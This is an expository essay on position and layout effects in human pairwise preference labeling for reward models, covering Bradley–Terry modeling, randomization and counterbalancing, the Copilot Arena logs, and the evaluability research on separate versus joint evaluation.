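The value 0.996 is exactly right for the preference averaged equally over both orders, but too small as an estimate of Δ, the difference that would drive choices if position had no effect. Statisticians call this discrepancy non-collapsibility. In a logistic model, averaging over one cause changes the estimated strength of another even when the two are independent and there is no confounding to remove.

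The shrinkage also varies with Δ, and *DIAL* points out that, as a result, data averaged over both orders generally don't fit any single set of Bradley–Terry scores. Suppose three responses have true scores of 2, 1 and 0, and δ = 1. The fitted difference between each pair of neighbors is 0.80, which would put the best and worst 1.60 apart, but comparing those two directly gives 1.67. With δ = 0.13, the mismatch is about 0.001, far too small to notice in human labels.

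### Raters who click one side regardless

Position does more damage if its effect comes from raters who ignore the text. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) models crowd workers who sometimes judge the items as the Bradley–Terry model describes and otherwise react to irrelevant features of the task, such as an item's place on the screen or its background design.

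Suppose 20% of the labels come from people who always click the same side, and everyone else prefers A 80% of the time. With random order, A is on the clickers' side in half of the comparisons, so they choose it half the time:

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%

The fitted difference falls from 1.39 to 1.05. If A had always been on the side that the inattentive raters click, its win rate would have been 84%, and on the other side 64%. Random order removes the bias towards a side, but it can't recover the judgments that these raters never made. Even if every attentive rater preferred A, its win rate would be 90%.

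This loss is proportional to the share of clickers, so squaring doesn't shrink it as it did the previous loss. The *HelpSteer2-Preference* gap would also arise if 6.6% of the labels came from people who always click Response 2. Under random order, a true 80% preference would then be measured as 78.0%, compared with 79.9% if position added a fixed 0.13 to the score difference. Both explanations produce the same win rates for the two positions, so those rates can't distinguish them. Worse, if clickers are split evenly between left and right, each position wins 50% of the time, but every preference is still pulled toward 50%.

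Some methods try to identify position-biased raters after the labels are collected. Crowd-BT, an older model for crowdsourced comparisons, gives each worker a reliability score. Bugakova and colleagues show that it treats a worker who follows position as a random guesser, so that worker's labels contribute nothing. Another approach discards every label from a worker with a position bias. Bugakova and colleagues object that this throws away good labels from people who follow position only when they are tired or confused. Their model can keep those labels, but it has to infer from the answers which ones reflect the items.

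### Estimating the position effect as well

A collector who has recorded the order can include δ in the fit and estimate Δ directly. Statistical software commonly offers this option, which the package described in *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) calls a "home advantage" effect. *Studying Detection Rule Generation as a Unified Task* (2026), which compares automatically written detection rules, uses both remedies. It randomizes and balances the order of its comparisons, includes a position term in the fit, and calculates the reported win rates from the score differences alone.

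*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) relies on random order without adding a position term. Its code editor extension shows programmers two suggested completions, one above the other, and counts the one they accept as the winner. The extension randomizes which model is on top, and the researchers fit an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to more than 11,000 votes. If the position effect among these programmers is as small as 0.13, leaving out the term has almost no effect on the results. The extension also logs which model was on top, so the researchers can check how large the effect is.

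If the order was not random, the position term is a weaker substitute for randomization. *DIAL* gives the exact condition under which a fit can separate scores from the order effect. The simplest way to meet it is to show some pairs in both orders and include enough comparisons to link all the items. The condition fails if a new model always appears on the left and the older models always appear on the right. Raising the new model's score by 0.13 and lowering the left side's advantage by 0.13 would then predict the same results.

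In *Estimating Position Bias*, Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2019) estimated position effects in search results from old logs of several ranking functions, without new swaps. Different functions put the same documents in different places, which supplies the variation that a fixed order lacks. Like the position term, the method depends on a model of how position acts. The Bradley–Terry model with a position term assumes that δ is the same for every pair.

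### When the effect of order depends on the content

That assumption may fail. Suppose a long response beats a short one in 60% of comparisons when it comes first and 48% when it comes second. With random order, it wins 54% of comparisons on average, and the reward model learns a reward difference of ln(54/46), or 0.16, in its favor. But raters who saw the long response second slightly preferred the short one.

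Randomizing the order doesn't show which order gives the truer preference. Raters who start with the long response may be tired by the end of it and skim the short one, in which case 60% overstates the preference for the long response. Or raters who start with the short response may feel they already have their answer and give up on the long one halfway, in which case 48% understates that preference. Randomization weights both groups equally, whether or not they read equally carefully.

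A single δ could reproduce these two win rates, with Δ = 0.16 and δ = 0.24, and the preference without a position effect would then be 54%. But two parameters can always match two win rates, so evidence for a single δ has to come from other pairs. If the order effect is near 0.24 when one response is long and near zero when both are short, length and order interact. Random order makes this comparison possible because it lets us measure the win rate in each position without confounding.

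Butler and Whelan analyze this case by treating a team at home and the same team away as two separate entrants, each with its own strength. Here, the long response shown first is compared with the short response shown second, and the long response shown second is compared with the short response shown first. Each comparison measures only the difference in strength between its own two entrants. Neither compares the long response shown first with the same response shown second, so further comparisons of this pair can't settle which of the long response's two strengths is the real one.

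The 54% also depends on the coin being fair. If the software put the long response first 70% of the time, the average would be 56.4%. Equal weights are a good choice because they treat the two positions symmetrically, but they aren't based on how people will use the finished system, where a user usually sees only one response.

For this reason, some researchers keep the results from the two orders separate. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas with language models as judges, shows every pair in both orders. It separates pairs whose winner stays the same from pairs whose winner changes or where one order ends in a tie, because an average would hide the difference. This is harder with human raters. A rater who sees a pair twice may remember the first choice, and if different raters see the two orders, the winner may change because the raters differ.

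### Coin flips or equal numbers

Assigning positions by coin flip balances them only approximately. In 1,000 comparisons between X and Y, X will have the favored position about 500 times, with a standard deviation of 16. Counterbalancing looks safer because it fixes the number at 500.

For position effects of the size found in people, counterbalancing is hardly better than random order. In 1,000 comparisons, an imbalance of two standard deviations would give X the favored position about 532 times. With δ = 0.13, X's win rate is 6.5 points higher in that position than in the other, so the 32 extra comparisons raise its overall rate by about 0.2 points. The sampling error in that rate is 1.6 points. Counterbalancing would improve precision about as much as adding four comparisons.

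The ratio of the shift to the sampling error is the same in any subset. Among 100 pairs in which only X's response contains a table, the coin could easily put X in the favored position 60 times. That would shift X's win rate by about 0.65 points, which is about an eighth of the 5-point sampling error, as before. This matters for reward models because they can learn from hundreds of features, too many for any plan to balance one by one.

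Counterbalancing helps more when position has a strong effect. With δ = 1, the same two-standard-deviation imbalance in 1,000 comparisons shifts the win rate by almost 1.5 points, and counterbalancing gives the precision that would otherwise take about 270 more comparisons. This is a strong reason to balance the order for many language-model judges.

Showing every pair in both orders balances position perfectly but takes two judgments per pair, so a fixed budget covers half as many different pairs. *What Proves You Wrong* counts the two judgments as one observation, because treating them as independent would double the apparent sample size.

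Counterbalancing can also fail if it isn't randomized. Suppose the software puts the first response in the file on the left for odd-numbered pairs and on the right for even-numbered ones. If the file happens to list X first in the odd-numbered pairs and Y first in the even-numbered ones, X will always be on the left. Order is then as confounded as it was under the fixed script, even though the file's first response appears equally often on each side. Drawing at random which 500 of the 1,000 comparisons have X on the left avoids this and keeps the numbers equal.

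## How is random order carried out and checked in practice?

The rating software randomly picks the order of each pair before showing it and saves that order. Afterwards, the collector checks that the random draws were fair and measures how much position swayed the raters. The draw takes one line of code, so most mistakes come from drawing at the wrong point in the process or discarding the saved order.

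### One draw for each pair and each rater

The software should randomly choose the order separately for each rater and each pair. If it chooses only once per pair, everyone who judges that pair sees the same order. In the human evaluation for *Too Good to Be Real?*, 100 annotators each judged all 400 pairs, and the researchers randomized the order "at the item level". If this means one random choice per pair, 400 choices set the order for all 40,000 preference judgments.

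The researchers then took the majority verdict on each pair. Suppose 100 raters would split evenly between two answers, and position raises one answer's share to 53.3%, the figure from *HelpSteer2-Preference*. If all 100 see the same order, the answer in the favored position wins the majority in about three quarters of such pairs, ties aside. If half of them see each order, both answers are equally likely to win. Pooling many raters removes their individual noise but keeps any bias they share, so a majority verdict can magnify a small position effect. Across 400 pairs, the random draws of order should still roughly balance, which protects the study's overall win rates. But a reward model trained on the 400 verdicts would get much noisier labels than necessary.

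The collector should therefore show the two orders to different raters of the same pair. With three raters, the software randomly picks the order that two of them see, and the third sees the other order.

*Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (Gan, Mooney and colleagues, 2025) also randomized the sequence of the pairs. Four annotators with experience in data visualization compared short reports produced by AI agents. Each report had a chart and a paragraph of interpretation. The annotators judged all ten possible pairs from every set of five reports. For each pair, they rated both reports on qualities such as plausibility and actionability, then had to pick the left or the right one as better overall. Each report appears in four of the ten pairs, so annotators get to know it, and they may judge differently once they have warmed up or grown tired. A random sequence keeps these changes from favoring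 particular reports.

The researchers asked annotators to redo any choices that formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and this step could hide a position effect. A cycle may be a slip, but it also tends to appear when the reports are so close that annotators choose by side of the screen. Someone who chooses at random in all three comparisons produces a cycle a quarter of the time. Collectors who ask for corrections should keep the original answers.

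Some interfaces ask raters to rank more than two responses. Four responses have 24 possible orders, and the simplest method is to draw one at random. A collector with few raters can rotate the responses instead. The orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC put every response in every place once. But B comes directly after A in three of the four, and a good answer may look worse right after an excellent one. The orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB also put every response in every place once, and each response directly follows every other response exactly once. The software can assign these orders to raters at random.

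### How Copilot Arena sets the order

Chi and colleagues report how Copilot Arena, the code editor extension from the previous section, sets the order of completions and which ones people chose. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on code completions from ten models. They were unpaid but got free use of the models. The extension shows two completions as "ghost text", which is suggested code that is not yet part of the file. Tab accepts the top completion and shift+tab accepts the bottom one. Users can also ignore both and keep typing.

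The extension draws the order at random and waits until both completions are ready before showing either. If it showed each one as soon as it was finished, users would often read the faster model's completion first, and the reading order would depend on the model despite the random draw. Because of the wait, the slower model sets the delay for both, and users are less likely to accept either completion after a long delay. Chi and colleagues therefore paired fast models more often, which cut the median delay from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. This changes which models are paired, but the order within each pair is still random.

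The extension also repeats the first line of code in the top completion. Otherwise the top completion would be only partly ghost text and the bottom one entirely ghost text, which seemed more likely to confuse users in pilot studies. Random order would have spread the confusion evenly over the models, but it would still have affected the votes.

The extension saves finished pairs so that they can reappear if the user keeps typing. Any system that does this has to save the order with the pair. If the software randomized the order again, the completions might swap places in front of the user, and the saved order might not be the one the user had read.

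The extension shows only one completion if the two are identical or if one model returns nothing. Users can accept a lone completion only with tab, so a count of choices by position should leave these cases out.

The remaining difference between the slots is that the top completion is always assigned to tab, which is easier to press than shift+tab. Random order gives each model this advantage equally often.

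### Testing whether the draw was fair

Copilot Arena's log records which model was on top, along with a user ID and the delay and length of each completion. A collector with such a log can count how often each model was on top. If the order is random, a model in 2,000 comparisons should be on top about 1,000 times, and the count will be within 45 of that in about 95% of cases. With ten models, there is roughly a 40% chance that at least one falls outside this range even with a fair draw. A limit of three standard deviations, or 67, causes far fewer false alarms.

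The same test works for any property that existed before the draw. The longer response should be on top half the time, and so should the response that came first in the source file. The count is worth repeating for each software version, since an update can break the draw halfway through a project. An imbalance beyond what chance allows usually points to a bug in the draw or a gap in the records.

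The count should include every pair that the software displayed, even if the rater declined to choose. Copilot Arena served over 4.5 million suggestions for its 11,604 votes, so users ignored nearly all of them. Suppose many users read only the top completion and accept it if it is good. They will accept more often when a strong model is on top, so the strong model will be on top in well over half of the votes even though the draw was fair. Dropping ties and verdicts such as "both bad" before testing can cause the same problem.

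### An 86% preference for the top completion

Chi and colleagues report that users chose the first completion 86% of the time, which corresponds to a position effect of ln(0.86 / 0.14), or about 1.8. This is fourteen times the effect of 0.13 that, as noted in the previous section, would hardly matter if position were left out of the Copilot Arena fit.

They checked whether users were pressing tab automatically. The median time to a vote was 6 seconds for the first completion and 9 seconds for the second, so they concluded that choosing the first was not automatic. Six seconds rules out a pure reflex for a typical vote, but it doesn't show that users compared the completions, because someone can read the first one, find it good enough and accept it within that time. A second result also suggests that users who chose the first may not have compared them. When the two completions were more alike,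 users who chose the second took longer, as we would expect of people comparing them closely, but users who chose the first did not.

The log can't separate the effect of the top position from the effect of the easier key unless the extension assigns tab to the bottom completion for some users. The extension should randomly assign the keys once per user, because people couldn't relearn them for every completion. The swap would annoy people who use tab to accept suggestions in other tools, which may be reason enough not to do it.

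Because the order was random, the 86% share shrinks the gaps between models but doesn't put the wrong model at the top of the ranking. The published scores of the best and worst models differ by 0.22, so the best would beat the worst about 55% of the time. If position adds a fixed amount to each score difference, the best would win about 61% of the time without a position effect. If instead 72% of the votes came from people who always press tab, the best model won about 70% of the remaining votes.

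Chi and colleagues fitted the scores with a logistic regression that codes the top model in each comparison as +1 and the bottom model as −1, with an outcome of 1 if the top model won. They left out the intercept, the constant that a regression normally includes, which in this setup is the position term δ. They could estimate it by changing one setting. With a position effect this large, including it would improve the comparison of closely matched models about as much as doubling the number of votes.

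Raters with opposite habits can still cancel out in a single position term, so the collector should also count each rater's choices by side. A rater with no side preference would very rarely choose the left response in 40 of 50 judgments. Copilot Arena's users cast only about seven votes each on average, which is too few for this check. If everyone chose the top completion 86% of the time, about a third of the users with seven votes would choose it every time.

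Small projects also collect too few judgments to measure the overall position effect reliably. A collector needs about 1,800 judgments for an 80% chance of detecting that one position wins 53.3% of the time. The protocol of Gan and colleagues yields 240 if all four annotators judge 30 pairs in each of two datasets. Randomizing the order still protects a study this small from position effects.

A strong position effect also distorts the agreement between raters, which collectors often use to judge data quality. Two people who each choose the top response 86% of the time will agree on 76% of evenly matched pairs if they see the same order, and on 24% if they see opposite orders. A collector who shows everyone the same order will therefore report higher agreement. Collectors can see how much of the agreement comes from position by calculating it separately for raters who saw the same order and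 raters who saw opposite orders.

Most data collectors will probably find a smaller effect than Copilot Arena's, because its users want to get on with their code, while a paid rater's job is to compare the responses. But the result shows that a strong position effect can remain after a designer takes several sensible precautions, and in this case it was visible only in the log.

### What a released dataset should keep

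A useful record contains:

- identifiers for the two responses, and the models that wrote them
- the order in which this rater saw them
- an identifier for the rater, which can be a pseudonym
- the version of the interface
- the times of display and choice
- the choice itself, including ties and refusals to choose

Many released datasets keep only the prompt, a "chosen" response and a "rejected" one, and the texts don't reveal which response was shown first. Readers therefore can't count wins by position, fit a position term, or check any claim in the documentation that the order was random. Any effect of order on the fitted scores looks like a real preference.

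If the developer has combined several raters' choices into one winner, the release needs each rater's judgment and the order that rater saw, because the raters may have seen different orders. It also needs the names of the models, because wins by slot alone can't separate a position effect from stronger models appearing more often in one slot, as *HelpSteer2-Preference* illustrates.

Another problem with chosen and rejected columns is that the winner always comes first. If a developer trains a model to compare two responses and feeds it the pairs in that order, the model will learn that the first response always wins. Developers therefore randomize the order within each pair before training. This removes the pattern, but the new order is unrelated to the one the human raters saw.

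### Why shuffling after labeling doesn't count

Wedgwood and colleagues shuffled 27,734 pairs from three datasets of human preferences in this way. They describe B as the second response shown, but that was true only for the language models that later judged the pairs. The program assigned the label B at random after people had judged the pairs, so it doesn't indicate which response they saw second.

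The even split between A and B in the human choices is therefore evidence only that the shuffle worked. To find out how position affected the raters, one would have to check whether the three original datasets recorded which side each response appeared on.

The language models judged the pairs after the shuffle, with A first and B second. Because the shuffle randomly decided which response was B, B was no better than A on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred B in 61.2% of pairs, GPT-5.1 in 53.1% and Gemini 3 Flash Preview in 52.1%. With this many pairs, chance would rarely move the share by more than 0.6 points, so all three results are real position effects. They may partly reflect a preference for the letter B, since the second response was always labeled B, much as the top slot always went with the tab key in Copilot Arena. The shares understate the effect on close pairs, where position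 matters most.

Comparing the 50% for people with the 61.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 can't establish that people are less affected by position, although other data suggest that they often are.

### Which reward models can learn position

Most reward models, including several that Wang and colleagues at Nvidia trained, score one response at a time, so swapping the order of the two responses in the file doesn't change their training. Because their input doesn't include a response's position, these models can't learn that second responses tend to win, and position can affect them only through features of the text.

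A paired model reads the prompt and both responses together, labeled Response 1 and Response 2, and predicts which is better. It can learn a bias toward one position directly. If Response 2 won 53.3% of the decided pairs, a model that can't tell two responses apart will make fewer mistakes on the training data by choosing Response 2.

Wang and colleagues trained paired models of this kind to write out a justification and then name the winner. They tested the effect of leaving out the flipped copies described in the previous section, which swap the two responses and change the label to match. They used the RewardBench benchmark, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The overall score is the average accuracy over four categories.

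| Training data | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With flipped copies | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 | 88.1 |
| Without flipped copies | 95.8 | 76.1 | 89.5 | 86.0 | 86.8 |

The researchers think the gain of 1.3 points is probably due to weaker position bias. Most of the gain is in Chat-Hard, where the model has to tell a good response from a great one, while accuracy in Chat and Reasoning fell slightly. We would expect a slot preference to cause the most errors in close comparisons, so this pattern fits their explanation.

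Flipping also doubles the number of training examples. Giving the model up to three justifications per pair instead of one raised the Chat-Hard score even more, from 71.7 to 82.2, though that change did not involve position. Counting how often each version chose Response 2 would help show whether flipping worked by reducing position bias or by adding training data.

Adding a copy of each comparison with the responses and label swapped removes the imbalance between slots, but not the effect of the annotators' position bias on the original labels. If longer answers usually came second and annotators favored the second slot, a model trained on the combined data learns to prefer longer answers in either slot.

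Flipped copies are useless for a model that scores one response at a time, because both copies give it the same winner and loser. The models of this kind that Wang and colleagues trained with the Bradley–Terry formula also did better on the benchmark, scoring between 91.5 and 94.1 overall, while their best paired model scored 90.0. That paired model learned only to name the winner, without a justification.

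## Do people judge differently when responses are shown side by side?

Randomizing the order gives each response an equal chance of appearing in the favored position, but the data collector still decides whether raters see the responses one at a time or together, in columns or stacked, and in full or in scrolling panels.

### What each layout makes easy to compare

A rater who sees only the short answer to the sleep question can tell that it is clear and correct, but nothing on the screen shows that it leaves out morning light. When the long answer appears beside it, the omission is obvious, and so is the extra reading the long answer requires. Showing two responses together makes differences easy to spot, but showing one alone is closer to what a chatbot user normally sees.

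Some rating pages fall between showing answers side by side and showing each one alone. In the experiment by Koo and colleagues, workers opened the answers one after the other, so they knew there was a second answer while they read the first.

Side-by-side columns put matching passages close together, which helps a rater compare two short texts line by line. Each column gets only half the width, though, so code and wide tables are harder to read. Stacking the responses keeps the full width, but by the end of a long second response, the first has scrolled off the screen and the rater has to compare it from memory.

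If the page shows both responses in full, the rater can immediately see which is longer. Scrolling panels of equal height hide that difference, and a rater can decide without reaching the end of a response. Material at the end of a long response, such as a summary or an important warning, would then probably affect the rating less.

Most of this is only what we would expect from how people read. There is much more evidence on how judgments differ when raters see one response at a time or two side by side.

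### Why a second option can reverse a preference

Psychologists call judging options one at a time separate evaluation and judging them side by side joint evaluation. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, proposed that people can judge some attributes in isolation but others only by comparison. An attribute that is hard to judge in isolation has little influence when people see one option, and more when they can compare two.

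In one of his experiments, 112 students at the University of Illinois at Chicago imagined hiring a programmer to work in a language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 on the university's five-point scale, and the other had written 10 and had a 4.9. Hsee randomly showed each student either both candidates or just one, and asked what salary they would pay. The students had a clearer idea of what the grades meant than of whether 70 programs was a lot, averaging 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for programs on a four-point scale of clarity.

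Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average salaries:

| Candidate | Seen alone | Seen together |
|---|---|---|
| 70 programs, grade average 3.0 | $26,800 | $33,200 |
| 10 programs, grade average 4.9 | $32,700 | $31,200 |

When each student saw only one candidate, the one with better grades was offered $5,900 more. When students saw both, they offered $2,000 more to the one with more experience. Most of the change came from the experienced candidate, whose salary rose by $6,400 once students could compare that candidate's 70 programs with the other's 10. The $2,000 gap is weak evidence on its own (p = 0.1), but the $7,900 shift between the two conditions is far larger than chance would produce.

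Another experiment tested the explanation more directly. Hsee asked 202 students what they would pay for one or both of two CD players. One held 20 discs and had 0.01% sound distortion, and the other held 5 discs and had only 0.003%. Students who saw one player would pay more for the 20-disc player, while students who saw both would pay more for the 5-disc player. Hsee then told other students that distortion in most players ranges from 0.002% to 0.012%. Given this range, students valued the player with less distortion more, whether they saw one or both.

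If Hsee is right, layout should matter less to raters who already have a standard for comparison. Someone who has read thousands of model responses probably knows what a thorough answer to a common question looks like, while a new rater, or an experienced one facing an unfamiliar topic, doesn't. Experienced raters also remember earlier responses. Hsee and colleagues point out that someone who judges options at different times may recall an earlier option and compare, so the evaluation is not purely separate.

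Hsee (1998) found that people who saw one dinnerware set at a time valued a set of 24 intact pieces above a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. The preference reversed when people saw both sets together. By analogy, raters who score answers separately might prefer a short, flawless answer to a long one with one visible mistake, but favor the long one when they can see how much more it covers.

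Raters have more information in joint evaluation, but their preferences there aren't necessarily truer, because a comparison can also inflate differences that would never matter to someone who sees a single option. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, notes that the experiments leave open whether either way of evaluating is reliable.

### Marking errors in one translation or two

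Salaries and dinnerware are far from text, so the experiment of Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, is more informative here. Professional translators judged news translations from Chinese to English and from English to German in three set-ups:

- In separate marking, the translator sees one translation, highlights each error and labels its type and severity.
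- In side-by-side marking, the translator does the same with two translations of the same text on the screen.
- In side-by-side ranking, the translator sees two translations and marks on a five-point scale which is better, without labeling errors.

The same three translators judged a given translation in every set-up. Separate and side-by-side marking differ only in layout, but ranking also changes the task.

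Song and colleagues measured agreement among translators with a statistic that is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. They also measured consistency, which is the share of errors that translators highlighted the same way when the same error appeared in two translations.

| Set-up | Agreement, Chinese–English | Agreement, English–German | Consistency, Chinese–English | Consistency, English–German | Time per translation |
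|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate marking | 0.22 | 0.23 | 27% | 45% | baseline |
| Side-by-side marking | 0.25 | 0.36 | 68% | 79% | about 20% more |
| Side-by-side ranking | 0.24 | 0.24 | – | – | about 60% less |

Agreement rose clearly only when translators marked errors in German translations side by side. Ranking barely improved agreement over separate marking, but translators could rank about three pairs in the time they need to mark errors in one.

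The gains in consistency are much larger, but layout may not explain all of them. Consistency also rose between translations that were never shown together, from 27% to 47% for Chinese and from 46% to 64% for German. These gains were about half as large as those for translations shown side by side. Song and colleagues suggest that working side by side sharpened the translators' standards overall. Some of the gains could also come from other changes over time, because the translators did the separate marking in 2023 and both side-by-side tasks in 2024, with other annotation work in between.

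The same caution applies to the findings on which kinds of errors translators marked. In the English translations from Chinese, translators marked 13,275 errors when they saw one version and 9,779 when they saw two. Style errors fell from 3,865 to 1,728, but major accuracy errors, which change the meaning, rose from 2,120 to 3,027. Translators had relabeled some style and terminology errors as accuracy errors. Song and colleagues also reviewed 50 segments from one system and found many accuracy errors that translators had missed when they saw that translation alone.

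This is roughly what the evaluability hypothesis would predict. A translator can notice awkward English in a single text, but a mistranslation that reads smoothly is easier to catch when the other version says something different. The German translations showed no comparable shift, with accuracy errors making up 32.5% of the total in separate marking and 34.5% side by side. Song and colleagues think this may be because English and German are close, which makes fluency the main difficulty.

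The shifts hardly affected the ranking of translation systems. For Chinese, all three set-ups picked the same winner in each of five pairs of systems. For German, the ranking set-up disagreed with the other two on one pair, by a margin well within chance. Results for individual segments were less stable. Song and colleagues scored how often two set-ups ordered the same two translations the same way, and the averages ranged from 0.55 to 0.64. Part of the disagreement comes from ties, which were more than twice as common for Chinese when translators marked errors side by side. This instability matters less for a leaderboard, which averages over many segments, than for a reward model, which learns from individual comparisons.

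It is unclear how far these results extend to long responses. The Chinese segments averaged about 32 words in English and the English source segments about 72, while model responses often run to several hundred. In the side-by-side set-ups, translators agreed most on the shortest third of segments, which suggests that the benefit of seeing both texts may shrink as texts get longer.

### Do ratings and choices record the same preference?

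Seeing a second response may change what raters notice, so scores given one at a time and choices between pairs may record different preferences. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, using 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. In one format, 33 annotators recruited through a graduate computer science course rated single responses from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw the same responses in pairs, reshuffled, and chose A, B or neither. Two annotators judged each item in both formats.

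To compare the formats, Dsouza and Kovatchev converted each annotator's ratings of a pair into a verdict, with the higher-rated response winning. This verdict matched the same annotator's side-by-side verdict for 60% of pairs. For 12% of pairs, the annotator favored opposite responses in the two formats, and for the rest, one of the two verdicts was a tie.

Choosing between paired responses did not produce clearly better data than rating them. Two annotators reached the same verdict on 59% of pairs when they chose directly and on 54% when their verdicts were derived from ratings. But they also picked opposite winners more often when choosing directly, in 19% of pairs compared with 14%. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence for the common assumption that preferences are easier to annotate than ratings.

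The hard items also differed between formats. The researchers called an item ambiguous if its two annotators were at least three points apart. The overlap between the items that were ambiguous as ratings and those that were ambiguous as choices was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers conclude that difficulty depends more on the format than on the response. Unrelated sets of these sizes would overlap by roughly 0.1 to 0.15, so the observed overlap is above chance but still small.

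I would hesitate to attribute all of this to format, though. With two annotators per item, one careless click can make an item look ambiguous, and a second round in the same format might also have changed the labels on the hard items. Changing the format reduced agreement about as much as changing the annotator did, but the experiment had no same-format round to show how often these annotators would have agreed with themselves.

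Separate ratings can also help distinguish a position effect from a difference in quality. Annotators chose response A in 43% of comparisons and B in 37%, which could be a position effect. But they had also given the top rating to 23% of the A responses and only 16% of the B responses when they saw each response alone, with no left or right position. Dsouza and Kovatchev therefore attribute the gap to quality. The ratings in *HelpSteer2-Preference* don't allow this check because its annotators always had both responses in front of them.

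That detail also limits what *HelpSteer2-Preference* can show about layout. Annotators saw both responses while rating and then while choosing, so the data compare ratings with choices within a single layout.

Even so, 45.5% of pairs in which both responses had the same helpfulness score had an overall winner. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia say this supports their view that choices separate responses more finely than ratings do. Two answers can both deserve a 3 out of 5 while one is still preferable. Their guidelines also told annotators to weigh instruction following, correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order, so better formatting could break a tie in helpfulness.

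But annotators couldn't call a tie, so averaging and rounding the three most similar choices would produce many winners even if nobody saw a difference. Suppose that annotators who are truly indifferent click "slightly better" for one side at random:

- With three annotators, all three agree by luck in 25% of pairs, and any other split averages out to no preference.
- With four annotators, at least three agree in 62.5% of pairs.
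- With five annotators, at least three always agree, so every pair gets a winner.

With three to five annotators per pair, 45.5% could easily be due to chance. A better test would give the equally rated pairs to a second panel. If the winners reflect real preferences, the two panels should pick the same response far more than half the time.

The opposite mismatch, unequal ratings with no overall preference, occurred in 7.4% of all pairs, or about a tenth of the pairs with unequal ratings. Wang and colleagues attributed it to disagreement among annotators, whose choices cancelled out.

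Rating first probably made annotators' choices agree more with their ratings. An annotator who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 3 would have to contradict that judgment to choose the second. Scoring correctness and verbosity may also have drawn attention to qualities that annotators would ignore if they only picked a winner. The correlation between score differences and choices is 0.90 in the Nvidia data. It was 0.55 in the experiment by Dsouza and Kovatchev, where annotators gave ratings and choices at different times. But the 0.55 comes from individual judgments, while the Nvidia figures are averages with the outliers removed, which raises a correlation whether or not the ratings influenced the choices. To measure that influence, Nvidia would have needed a randomly selected group of annotators who chose without rating first.

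### Adding information to the screen

Raters can judge a response against a second response or against a standard displayed in the interface. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues displayed a standard in the grid-world driving game described earlier, in which people compare two routes taken by a vehicle. Their tasks are sequences of decisions, so the effect sizes are weak evidence about text, but few experiments isolate the effect of the interface so cleanly.

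The two standards were points collected so far and better decisions, meaning that a route gives up fewer of the points that were still within reach. The researchers counted how often people's choices matched each standard, with and without a change to the interface or the training:

| Change | Match with points so far | Match with better decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant numbers beside each route | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
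| Training people in the standard | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training in one game, choices in another | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

The experiment in the first row is the closest to a change of layout. About 40 people in each group compared 35 to 50 pairs of routes. The routes were the same across groups, and everyone had learned the rules of the game beforehand. The screen showed the numbers without any instruction to use them, yet more than a quarter of all choices shifted towards favouring points so far.

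Training is a stronger intervention, because the final question also changed. People trained to count points were then asked which path had "the highest score so far", which is close to a test of arithmetic. Training had no effect on choices when people learned the decision standard in one game and applied it in another. The researchers suspect fatigue was the reason, and those participants did report more difficulty focusing.

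Rewording the question had the smallest effects. When people were asked which path had better immediate outcomes instead of which they preferred, their choices matched points so far about ten percentage points more often. Asking which path reflected better decision-making changed almost nothing, perhaps because people already tended to judge that way. Only nine people answered each version, and the test treats their roughly 430 choices as independent, so the gain is less certain than its p-value of 0.016 suggests.

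Rewording a question can also shift people's choices in a direction the designer didn't intend. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked which path people would prefer "to start with", hoping to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up. Choices moved significantly towards the decision standard instead.

Rating screens for text can include similar aids, such as a word count under each response, a warning beside a doubtful claim, or highlighting where two answers differ. Although these aids apply equally to both responses, a word count makes length easier to judge, so Hsee's argument implies that raters would give length more weight. That would help the longer response with raters who want detail and hurt it with raters who want brevity.

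### What layout does to the label

Position adds a fixed amount to the score of whichever response is in the favored slot. A layout that both responses share works differently, because it can change how much each quality of the text counts. Suppose a rater cares about coverage and directness. The score difference between two responses is then

Δ = (weight of coverage × difference in coverage) + (weight of directness × difference in directness)

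Suppose the long sleep answer is one unit better on coverage and one unit worse on directness. The weights below are invented, but they follow the pattern in Hsee's experiments. When raters score one answer at a time, they barely notice missing advice, so coverage has a weight of 0.3 and directness 0.6. The weighted difference, Δ, is −0.3, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the long answer 43% of the wins. When raters see the answers side by side, the missing advice stands out and the weight of coverage rises to 0.8. Δ is now +0.2, and the long answer wins 55% of the time.

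Randomizing the order does not remove this reversal. The long answer wins 55% of side-by-side comparisons whether it is on the left or the right, and if there is also a position effect, random order cancels it in both layouts. Two teams could use the same responses, similar raters and perfectly random order, and still train reward models that disagree about which sleep answer is better, with no sign of a problem in either team's data.

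In the causal graph, a layout that stays the same for every comparison is an effect modifier held at a single value. It can't be a confounder, because it doesn't vary. The labels are valid for that layout, but we don't know whether they would be similar in another one.

When responses are stacked vertically, the lower one may start below the edge of the screen, which puts it at a disadvantage. Random order spreads that disadvantage evenly. But raters also have to remember the first response, which may favor answers with a memorable opening in either slot, and random order wouldn't remove that effect.

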